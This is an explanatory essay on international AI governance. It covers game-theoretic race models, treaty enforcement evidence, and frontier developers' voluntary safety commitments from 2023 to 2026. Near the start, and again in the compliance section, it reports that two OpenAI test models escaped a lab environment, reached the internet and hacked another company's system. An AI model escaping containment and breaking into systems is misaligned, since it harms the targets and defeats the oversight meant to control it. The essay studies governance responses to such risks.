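# International AI governance bodies and voluntary commitments: which design features change what frontier developers do

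## What an international body can do, and how to tell whether it works

International AI governance is the set of agreements, organisations and shared rules that states use to try to influence how artificial intelligence develops beyond their own borders. Much of it concerns frontier AI, which refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training these models takes a great deal of compute, meaning both the specialised chips and the calculations they perform.

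An intergovernmental body is an organisation that states set up and run by treaty or informal agreement. Several already discuss AI, but no worldwide body can currently sanction a frontier developer. A sanction here means a penalty, such as a fine, trade ban or public listing, for breaking a rule or staying outside an agreement. Many of the companies' safety promises are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no authority can punish them for breaking. A binding rule is a duty in law or treaty that has legal consequences if broken.

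Pressure for measures stronger than voluntary commitments grew in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's internal system, as Gold reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The following week employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures. The signatories think the world lacks the tools to deliberately pace automated AI development, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

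### Why parties that prefer caution may still race

The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since called racing ahead at all costs absurd given the stakes, Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). So why don't these people slow down?

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing may not serve a state's own interest, because it raises the risk of catastrophe for the racer too and makes the opponent more likely to race. The paper therefore rejects the usual view that states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing whatever the other does, although both end up worse off than if both had held back.

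Which reading is right depends on how bad the parties think a catastrophe would be, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put numbers on this. In their model two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins it loses control of the system 15 per cent of the time, and everyone bears the cost. Call that cost C and measure it against the value of winning safely, which counts as 1. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1 (winner takes all); s is the chance that a racer's victory is safe, here 0.85; σ is the uncertainty about whether anyone can build the thing at all. For two equally capable states the model gives two thresholds:

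- Pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses when C ≥ ½ × W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) − 1.
- Pausing is the best reply even to a rival that races when C ≥ ½ × sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) − 1.

B is (1 − s)/σ, the boost from racing. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6 both states race, regardless of goodwill. Above 8.9 both pause. In between, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, and each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Roussel and colleagues call this middle region "Trust" and the lower one "Preemption". They also find a region where the leader pauses and the laggard races, which requires unequal states. If losing the race is less harmful, say W = 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9.

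Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The exact figures depend heavily on the 15 per cent, but the distinction between the regions seems more robust. In the Trust region a body can do a lot just by letting each side see that the other has stopped, while in the Preemption region it has to change the payoffs.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once capabilities run ahead of safety, a disaster can end both firms' profits. In equilibrium, the firms race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels, either can happen. Because the firms care only about their own lost profits, they tolerate danger that the public would not. Holding back is harder to sustain if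 each firm sees the other's new capabilities only when they are deployed, because a cheater can build up a lead before its rival responds.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game with a similar structure. The unsafe move scores more in every round, whatever the other player does. Over a whole race, two players who always play safe can expect 59 points each, while two who never do can expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin. Two unsafe players therefore do worse than two safe ones once the risk of ruin passes about 13 per cent, but the unsafe move's advantage in each round stays the same. As the title indicates, falling behind pushes players towards unsafe choices.

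A legislature can end such a race within its own country by making the safe move compulsory. This is much harder across national borders, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, and an international body would have to fill that gap.

### What a body can add

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists jobs an international body could do. Such a body could build expert agreement about risks, so that governments at least argue from the same facts. It could also set safety standards and help countries apply them, so that national regulators don't each have to work out the rules alone. Gold reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked for an international standards body of this kind. A standard also makes a vague promise to be careful specific enough that others can see when a party breaks it.

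Verification means checking whether a party keeps its promises, and some forms are more intrusive than others. The least intrusive is self-reporting. A somewhat more intrusive body examines whether each country has adopted the right laws and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. The most intrusive version for AI would involve detecting and inspecting large data centres, roughly as nuclear inspectors visit reactors. Ho and colleagues warn that states find it harder to agree to more intrusive monitoring, partly because inspections might expose state secrets to a rival.

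An international body can also change incentives through rewards and sanctions. A conditional reward goes only to those who join and comply; Ho and colleagues suggest access to advanced AI or to computing resources. As a sanction, members could refuse to import AI from countries that the body has not certified, much as states close their airspace to flights from places without international aviation certification. That sanction would also affect states that never joined, which matters because a rule that applies only to willing states leaves the rest free to race.

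### Binding and enforced are different properties

Company pledges are the least binding commitments in this range. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. After this unilateral step, the essay proposes coordination among companies in democracies and then agreement with authoritarian governments, moving from a promise towards a treaty.

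Informal clubs of states, such as the G7 and the G20, fall between a pledge and a treaty. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, separates these clubs from small secretariats that support a particular treaty and from formal organisations with a founding document, such as the World Health Organization. A treaty organisation with its own inspectors is furthest from a pledge, and the usual model for one is the International Atomic Energy Agency.

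Rules don't always get stronger along this range, because a rule can be binding without anyone enforcing it. Raustiala notes in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (2000) that many states have signed human rights treaties with seemingly little intention of complying. Some nonbinding rules, meanwhile, are enforced. The Financial Action Task Force, an informal body against money laundering, publicly lists countries that fall short of its recommendations, even though these lack treaty force.

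Promises without legal force can achieve more than binding ones. When states around the North Sea made both kinds of commitment on marine pollution, the non-binding ones were far more ambitious and set clear percentage cuts that regular reviews could easily check. A protocol to Europe's acid rain convention obliged its parties only to freeze their emissions of nitrogen oxides. Some of them also made a non-binding promise to cut emissions by 30 per cent, and Raustiala reports case studies suggesting that they cut more than they otherwise would have. He argues that governments care about complying with law and therefore make their binding commitments less ambitious. He admits that the evidence is not robust, and he thinks non-binding promises need serious review at a high political level and may work best among liberal democracies. That last condition raises a difficulty for AI, because China,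 one of the two leading powers, is not a liberal democracy.

### Compliance and effect

Compliance means doing what a rule or pledge calls for, while effect is the difference the rule makes to what happens. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch anyway, so the quotas changed almost nothing even though compliance looked nearly perfect. (The Soviet Union was later found to have falsified its figures.) Raustiala's opposite example is the speed limit, which most drivers break but which probably still slows them down. When Montana dropped its numerical daytime limit, the share of drivers above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent within months.

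A company that promises to test its models when it already tests them can keep the promise without changing what it does. Measuring the effect of a promise or rule therefore requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what the company would have done without it. The estimate also has to allow for selection effects, the bias that arises when the companies that join an agreement are those that would have behaved that way anyway.

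For frontier AI, an effect has to show up as an observable change in what companies train, test, secure, release, delay or withdraw. These are the frontier AI outcomes to look for:

- **Tests run.** A developer checks a model for dangerous abilities, or lets outsiders check it, when it would otherwise have skipped the test.
- **Weights secured.** A developer protects the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, better than before. Anyone who copies them has the model.
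- **Releases delayed or withdrawn.** A developer holds a model back, restricts who may use it, takes it off the market or stops a training run.
- **Incidents reported.** A developer tells an authority or the public about an accident that it could have kept quiet.

The list leaves out declarations and new institutes. Roussel and colleagues cite the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risk, which 28 countries signed, and the founding of national AI safety institutes as signs that states take loss of control more seriously. These are reasonable evidence of how states perceive the risk, but a government can sign a declaration without any company changing its behavior.

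An outcome can also occur without any rule requiring it. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July breach forced the company to pause its own model training. By his account, this frontier AI outcome resulted from fright, so it can't be credited to an international body.

### When keeping a rule pays

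Suppose a party would gain G by cheating. Let p be the chance that others detect the cheating and q the chance that, after detection, somebody actually imposes the penalty. S is the sanction and R the reward that the cheater loses. A party that cares only about its own payoff complies when

G < p × q × (S + R).

Suppose the gain from cheating is G = 100 and the threatened loss is S + R = 300. If p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.5 × 300 = 90, which is less than the gain, so cheating is still worthwhile. Without better inspectors or a bigger fine, raising q to 0.7 increases the expected loss to 126, and cheating is no longer worthwhile.

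Raising p to 0.84 and leaving q at 0.5 would give the same 126, but improving detection takes different work from making punishment more likely. Detection is largely a technical matter, and it limits what states can sensibly ban. The 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground ones, which nobody could detect from a distance, according to *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express. Punishment depends on politics, because members have to agree on it and often lose trade or goodwill by imposing it. Embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei proposes would raise p but not directly affect q. If q were 0.3, the expected loss would fall back to 90 even with p = 1.

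G also grows with the ambition of the rule. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, illustrate this with two countries that start from tariffs of 100 per cent and punish cheating by suspending their deal. Threatening to suspend it for two periods is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. Even the threat of permanent suspension can't sustain a cut deeper than about 37 per cent, because a country would then gain more by cheating than it would lose from the suspension.

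The biggest worry about applying the condition to AI is probably that G may be too large for any penalty to outweigh. The New Indian Express quotes Donald Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." A government that believes this puts G far above any fine or trade ban. With G = 1,000 and S + R = 300, cheating is still worthwhile even when detection and punishment are both certain. The winner might also become too powerful for anyone to punish, which would push q towards zero when it mattered most. An agreement would then have to catch cheating early, while the gain is still small.

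The condition leaves out parties that break rules because they lack the money, staff or technical skill to follow them. A bigger sanction does not help a regulator with no engineers. It also leaves out parties that misread an ambiguous text or make honest mistakes. Nothing in the reports of the July escape suggests that OpenAI meant its models to hack anyone, so there was no gain from cheating to deter, though a penalty might still make a company more careful. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes think causes like these explain most treaty breaches, and they recommend help and transparency over punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that treaties do well without punishment mainly because most of them require little, which here means that G was small to begin with.

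Reputation and conviction are missing too. Acid rain did little harm in Britain, but campaigners used the international targets to embarrass the government into action. Germany changed course and began to press for stricter rules after the convention's shared monitoring programme showed that it was suffering from acid rain, as Raustiala recounts from the work of the political scientist Marc Levy. Shared evidence about AI accidents could similarly shrink G, because a developer that comes to believe a reckless race could destroy it has less to gain from cheating.

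## Do treaties with enforcement work better? The statistical evidence

If parties cheat when the expected penalty is too small, treaties with penalties should change behaviour more than treaties without them. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tested this across treaties of every kind in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Their pooled analysis uses 82 of these studies, with 199 separate estimates covering 53 treaties. They call the 82 the higher-quality studies, but co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that these studies qualified because they reported their results in enough detail to combine.

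The outcomes ranged from trade to torture, so the team put them on one scale by converting each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how uncertain the estimate is). A Z-statistic therefore depends on both the size of an effect and the certainty of the estimate. If a treaty shifted an outcome by a tenth of a standard deviation, a tiny effect, a study with 100 observations would give a Z of about 0.5 and one with 10,000 would give about 5, assuming half the observations in each came from members. Pooled Z-statistics are thus better at showing whether effects reliably point the intended way than how big they are. The review's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016), had called for expressing effects in standard deviations, with 0.2 counting as small and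 0.8 as large, which would have measured size more directly.

Trade and finance treaties were the only group that consistently achieved what their drafters intended. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade even did well on social outcomes, as it was associated with less child labour and easier migration to new member countries. They found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child performed worst and was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some of the other treaties may lack good studies, so the lack of a measurable effect doesn't prove that they had none.

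### Two environmental treaties

The team also recorded which of four mechanisms each treaty included. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* describes them as transparency (sharing information), oversight (monitoring), complaints (settling grievances) and enforcement (punishing breaches). A treaty counted as having enforcement if it allowed a court, committee or other legal authority to impose a specific sanction or other consequence, such as fining a country or expelling it from a treaty body. Because the coding records what a treaty allows, a penalty that nobody has ever imposed counts the same as one that members use every year.

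Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only one of the four associated with better results. The evidence for this is thin, as shown by the counts from the paper that Yun cites in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds*.

| Field | Treaties | With enforcement | Pooled result for the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Consistent effect in the intended direction |
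| Environment | 5 | 2 | No significant effect |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | No significant effect |

The enforcement result comes from two environmental treaties, compared with 31 treaties that had no enforcement. Two treaties can easily do well for reasons unrelated to their penalties. If a third of all treaties succeeded, two picked at random would both succeed about one time in nine. Several studies of the same treaty don't help much, because they all share whatever else is unusual about it. No security treaty in the sample had an enforcement mechanism, so Poirier and Hoffman are extrapolating from environmental treaties when they suggest that penalties could improve security treaties. If an AI agreement would resemble arms control, applying the result to it requires the same large extrapolation.

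The sample is much better balanced in trade and finance, where nine treaties had enforcement and eleven didn't. Enforcement made no difference there, and Poirier told Nautilus that these treaties "worked regardless". Perhaps countries have little temptation to cheat on trade deals. But trading partners can also punish each other without an enforcement clause, by restoring their tariffs, and the coding would miss this. It would also miss informal punishment in arms control. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes that, according to Downs and colleagues, the expectation of punishment helped keep some US-Soviet arms agreements in force even though they had no formal enforcement provisions.

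Trade agreements allow a closer comparison because many contain clauses on labour standards, the environment and civil rights, only some of which are enforceable. Manchin and Santi (2022) compared the two kinds across more than 180 countries and several decades, and found no consistent improvement in the outcomes the clauses were meant to help. World Commerce Review's *Non-trade objectives in trade agreements* reports almost no significant effects from the enforceable clauses. The one exception was that workers' representation worsened under agreements that did not involve the EU. Both kinds of clause appear in the same type of agreement, so differences between policy fields can't easily explain the result. This is evidence that adding a penalty clause is not enough.

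Poirier and Hoffman call enforcement "the only modifiable treaty design choice with the potential to improve effectiveness". "Modifiable" means that negotiators can choose it, whereas they can't change a treaty's subject from human rights to tariffs. They say "potential" because the analysis finds an association between enforcement and effectiveness across treaties that differ in many other ways. Governments may accept penalties mostly where they expect to comply anyway, which would make enforcement look more useful than it is. Or they may insist on penalties mostly where cheating is tempting, which would make it look less useful than it is. Nobody knows which tendency is stronger in these 53 treaties.

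Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that studies found the largest effects when they measured from signature, much smaller effects when they measured from ratification, and none when they measured from entry into force. This pattern is hard to explain by legal penalties, because a committee normally can't impose a penalty under a treaty that isn't yet in force. Hoffman thinks treaties work mainly through socialisation, meaning the contact, attention and shared expectations that negotiation creates. But governments that expect penalties may also adjust early, in which case a study that measures from entry into force would miss the change.

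### Manage or punish?

These numbers bear on a dispute that is about thirty years old. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, presume that states usually keep their treaties, because governments negotiate treaties that suit their interests, officials save effort by following a settled rule, and most of them feel some obligation to keep an agreement. They blame breaches on unclear wording, a lack of capacity, and social and economic change that took longer or went differently than the negotiators expected. They think a treaty needs only enough compliance to serve its purpose, and they would rather manage breaches than punish them.

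Downs and colleagues reply that most treaties require little of their members, which they attribute to selection. States avoid demanding treaties that they would be tempted to break, unless they are willing to take on the burden of enforcement. Someone who surveys existing treaties will therefore wrongly conclude that punishment is unnecessary. The right test would be a treaty that requires its members to give up something valuable.

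The pooled results fit this reply fairly well. Undemanding treaties should have measured effects close to zero, and Hoffman and colleagues found such effects in most fields. They also found no benefit from transparency or oversight, which are among the tools Chayes and Chayes favour. However, the four mechanisms don't include money or technical help, so they didn't test the remedy for states that lack capacity. Besides failing because it punishes nobody, a treaty can fail because important states don't join. Bernauer, Koubi and colleagues (2013) looked at membership of more than 200 environmental treaties and found that offers of assistance substantially increased the number of states that joined.

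The managerial explanation has difficulty accounting for breaches of the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, which limits air pollution in Europe. The text is clear, the parties had enough time to meet their targets, and states with more political capacity did not comply better. Confusion and incapacity therefore don't seem to explain the breaches, at least among fairly rich countries with a clear rule. This matters for frontier AI because the main host states, the United States and China, have plenty of engineers and lawyers. Vague rules could still cause compliance problems, since there is no settled definition of a dangerous training run.

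### Who signs in the first place

Most of the 82 studies compare states that joined a treaty with states that didn't, or the same states before and after they joined. Selection effects can make either comparison misleading. Suppose that half of 100 states favour open markets and keep their borders open to payments 90 per cent of the time, with or without a treaty, while the other half do so 40 per cent of the time. If 45 of the first group and 5 of the second sign a treaty on open payments that has no effect, the signatories will keep their borders open 85 per cent of the time and the others 45 per cent. The treaty will then appear to have added 40 percentage points.

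Political scientists have debated a similar real case. States that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for everyday transactions, such as buying imports. Members could effectively choose whether to accept, because another article let them keep older restrictions. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that states which had accepted the obligation restricted payments less, and she took this as evidence that the legal commitment influenced them.

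Jana von Stein disagreed in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). The IMF encouraged states to accept Article VIII once they were already in a position to comply, so acceptance might only identify states that would have complied anyway. She modelled acceptance and later conduct together to account for unobserved traits, such as a government's private enthusiasm for open markets, that could influence both. With that correction, she found that accepting Article VIII did little by itself to constrain states.

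Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same year, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They pointed out that a treaty can both attract states already inclined to comply and make them comply more, so evidence of screening doesn't rule out an effect. They also objected that von Stein's method relies on strong assumptions about how the hidden traits are distributed. When they matched states that had signed with similar states that hadn't, most of the difference in compliance remained. But matching only accounts for traits that researchers can measure, so it doesn't resolve von Stein's concern about hidden ones. The dispute is about how much of a government's motivation shows up in data. Data probably reveal even less about the motivation of AI companies, whose private views of the risk are hard for outsiders to observe.

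Selection can also make a treaty look harmful. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* notes that states may ratify human rights treaties they do not intend to keep in order to join an international organisation or reduce criticism. If repressive governments sign for such reasons just as they are becoming more repressive, the treaty will appear to have caused the change. Down To Earth reports that one study of the Convention Against Torture found signatories less likely to torture a year after signing, while another found that the treaty made torture more likely.

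Better methods can change the findings even for the children's convention, the treaty with the worst results. Simmons used a technique that tries to separate the effect of ratification from the reasons for ratifying. She found a weak positive effect on measles vaccination and no effect on vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. This is little evidence of success, but it is a reason to be cautious about the claim that the convention did harm.

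### A binding treaty and a voluntary code

The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control is a useful test of legal force without much enforcement, because it binds 181 countries but sets no penalty for those that don't comply. So few countries are outside the treaty that *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) compares global cigarette consumption before and after it, rather than comparing members with non-members. The data run from 1970 to 2015 and cover 71 countries, which account for over 95 per cent of the cigarettes smoked worldwide.

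They tested whether consumption fell faster after 2003, when states adopted the convention, than it had before. They also used each country's economy, political system, tobacco industry and level of development to forecast how much people would have smoked after 2003, and compared the forecast with actual consumption. Neither method showed that the global decline had sped up. The result was the same when they moved the starting point to 1999, when negotiations began, or to the year the convention became binding on each country.

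The global figure combines opposite results. In high-income and European countries, annual consumption was more than 1,000 cigarettes per adult below the forecast. In low- and middle-income countries and in Asia, it was more than 500 above. Government capacity could explain part of this difference, since taxes and advertising bans reduce smoking where governments fully carry them out. Hoffman and colleagues also mention that strict rules in one country can push companies towards countries with fewer rules, which would be a serious problem for AI as well. Alternatively, the forecasts may have been wrong about fast-growing economies. It's hard to tell because we can't observe what would have happened without the treaty.

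Defenders of the convention point to benefits that would not show up in a global trend. *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes how Uruguay relied on the convention when defending a tobacco control measure before a legal tribunal. A treaty can help protect governments that already want to act, even if it does little to persuade others.

The World Health Organization's code on recruiting health workers has no legal force. WHO members adopted it in May 2010 to discourage rich countries from actively recruiting doctors and nurses from countries with severe shortages. In *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*, Tam, Edge and Hoffman (2016) surveyed people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States four years after adoption, repeating questions from a survey done at eleven months. In both surveys, respondents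 reported no significant changes in policy or regulation as a direct result of the code. They blamed its voluntary status, competing domestic priorities and the existence of earlier codes.

This evidence is much weaker than the tobacco study. Only 44 of the 393 people on the list answered, and they gave their impressions of a policy's influence, with no comparison group. Still, other data are consistent with their answers. In the first official reporting round, in 2012, only 37 of 193 member states said they had taken steps to implement the code. US data for 2013 showed the number of doctors from sub-Saharan Africa joining the US workforce growing by 5.4 per cent a year.

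One of the earlier codes, Britain's, had a penalty. Under the 2004 version, the National Health Service could use only recruitment agencies that complied, and it could remove violators from the approved list, so an agency that broke the rules risked losing a very large customer. Neither the WHO code nor the tobacco convention has a comparable penalty, so their disappointing results can't show that penalties would have helped. But the tobacco result does suggest that making a promise legally binding is not enough to change the global outcome, even when nearly every country signs.

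### What an average says about AI

The pooled results are most useful as a starting expectation, and they don't settle much about any particular treaty. Someone who proposes an AI treaty with annual reports, expert meetings and no penalties should expect it to change little, unless there is a specific reason to think it will do better than similar treaties have.

A precise estimate of the average treaty's effect can still be a poor guide to the next treaty's effect. Suppose researchers estimated the average effect at 0.1 standard deviations, give or take 0.05. If the effects of individual treaties vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.3, the next treaty's effect could plausibly fall anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.7. More studies would narrow the estimate of the average but wouldn't reduce the variation between treaties.

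It's also unclear which average applies to an AI agreement. One that gives its members access to chips and markets looks somewhat like a trade treaty, and those tend to work, but one meant mainly to stop two military rivals from building something looks more like a security treaty. Poirier told Nautilus that treaties with fewer than five or so countries seem to have more impact than those with hundreds, and an AI agreement between a handful of states could cover most frontier developers. But he also suggested that small groups may do better because their members are already like-minded, and the United States and China are not.

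With few actors, a good average can also hide a complete failure. The world gets much of the health benefit if nine in ten countries cut smoking, but if nine in ten developers refrain from training a dangerous model, the tenth may still cause a catastrophe. An agreement to prevent such a catastrophe therefore needs to be judged by its least reliable member. If each of ten developers independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a rule, average compliance is 90 per cent, but the chance that all ten comply is only about 35 per cent. With two developers, it is 81 per cent.

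The studies that Hoffman and colleagues pooled treat states as the participants, but most frontier developers are companies. A penalty on a state changes what a developer does only if the state passes the pressure on through its own laws, contracts or export rules. Research on single regimes, such as work on capital flows after a money-laundering listing or on nuclear sanctions, can trace that pressure step by step. Similar research on AI companies has to start with what they promised before any state could punish them.

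## Voluntary commitments by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises about AI development to the Biden administration. Eight more companies followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to secure the weights of unreleased models, reward outsiders who find flaws, help people recognise AI-made content and publish what their models can and can't do. The last two promises, to research social risks and to use AI against problems such as climate change, were vaguer.

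Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined what the 16 companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. They used the wording of the eight promises to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Weight security, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity practices for weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. They made 480 judgements in total, giving a company 1 on an indicator if its own published documents showed that it met the indicator, and 0 otherwise.

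Wang and colleagues report that the average company scored about 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent (25 of 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent (four). Companies did worst on weight security, where the average across three indicators was 17 per cent. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points there, and the other eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Some of the zeros reflect a commitment poorly suited to the signatories, since a few of them largely don't develop models and had little to protect, but that doesn't explain Meta's score.

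### Disclosure, compliance and effect

The scoring gave companies no credit for actions they did not disclose. Only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, required them to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven and still score zero on them. A company might also have a good reason to withhold information, because describing how it detects insider threats helps insiders avoid detection. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the rule on the grounds that the companies made their promises in public, say they favour transparency, and control their own scores by deciding what to publish.

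A company's score is therefore roughly the share of promises it keeps multiplied by the share of its good conduct that it documents. A company that keeps 90 per cent of its promises and documents 60 per cent of its good conduct scores 54 per cent, the same as one that keeps 54 per cent of its promises and documents everything. The average score of 52 per cent doesn't show which kind of company is more common.

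The scores can also be too high. Wang and colleagues used only what companies published about themselves, so an exaggerated blog post could earn a point. Their automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, half a year before the first companies signed and eighteen months before Apple did, so companies could also earn points for work they did before signing. For example, OpenAI had hired outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023.

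The scores therefore measure disclosed compliance. They provide very little evidence of the commitments' effect, because there is no comparison group of companies that didn't sign. The pattern looks a lot like the result of selection. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, and companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. These may simply be the companies that already had safety teams. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a promise, partly to clarify what they changed because of it. The White House didn't ask for such a report in 2023 or set up any monitoring.

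The wording of the July 2023 commitments weakened them further, because they covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. Read literally, they required nothing of a company that never outdid GPT-4 and its contemporaries. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best, which at least covered every company still building bigger models.

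### Seoul: a document and a deadline

The next round was more specific. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework sets out which risks a developer would find intolerable, how it will test for them and what it will do if a model comes close to posing them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. Unlike the White House promises, this round included developers from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

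Twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework by March 2025, according to METR. The other eight faced no consequences. They included IBM, Samsung, China's Zhipu, and Mistral, the leading developer in France, which hosted the summit that served as the deadline.

The promise mostly does not explain why the three best-known developers among the twelve published their frameworks. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind a few days before the Seoul summit. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the last days before the Paris summit, and that timing is hard to explain without the deadline. This is probably the clearest effect of any voluntary commitment on AI companies before 2026. However, the effect was on what companies published, and a framework only matters if a company later runs a test or delays a release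 because of it.

Some of the documents were thin. The draft that xAI published in February 2025 applied only to future models, and the company missed its own May deadline for a final version, which it published in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish the model's safety document until weeks later. Sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, and nobody was responsible for deciding who was right.

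A company can also rewrite its framework. OpenAI did so in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* originally committed the company to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Time reported that a third version dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic would now delay development if it believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It argued that stopping alone achieves little if less careful competitors carry on. In exchange, it promised regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

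I think the companies could have made these changes in good faith. In the middle region of Roussel and colleagues' race model, pausing makes sense only for a party that expects its rival to pause too, and both companies wrote roughly that condition into their rules. But a conditional promise does little to reassure rivals. If every company may loosen its safeguards once one competitor does, the least careful company can set the standard for the rest.

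The Seoul commitments allow all this, because each company chooses its own thresholds and decides when to revise its framework. A developer that finds a threshold inconvenient can raise it and remain in compliance. Revisions can also make a framework stricter. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

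### The two agreements of autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Six weeks later, on 9 November, the French president Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris call for AI safety and security. The two agreements overlap in subject, but Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both.

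| | White House Accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories at launch | The US president and six companies | Six governments and ten companies |
| Monitoring | Controls on capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and against unintended hacking | Continuous risk management, real-time monitoring and internal red-teaming |
| Internal oversight | A team that checks the controls, and an independent board committee | A clear governance structure with independent oversight |
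| Outside checks | An independent auditor or evaluator for each company | Support for independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Who sets standards | The companies, at regular meetings | National authorities, plus a common framework still to come |
| Stopping a model | Not among the four layers | Mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use |
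| Publication | Not among the four layers | Capabilities, limits and known risks, and non-sensitive test results in a shared repository |
| Incidents | Each company fixes its own problems | Signatories share information on serious incidents |
| Whistleblowers | Not among the four layers | Governments offer confidential channels |
| Deadlines | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None |

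The Accord is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from both. Trump called the approach self-policing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms similarly: press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text at length, including a line in which the signatories accept that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

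The Accord's main advantage is that it now has deadlines. At a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee by then too. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, whereas nobody could check most of the 2023 promises.

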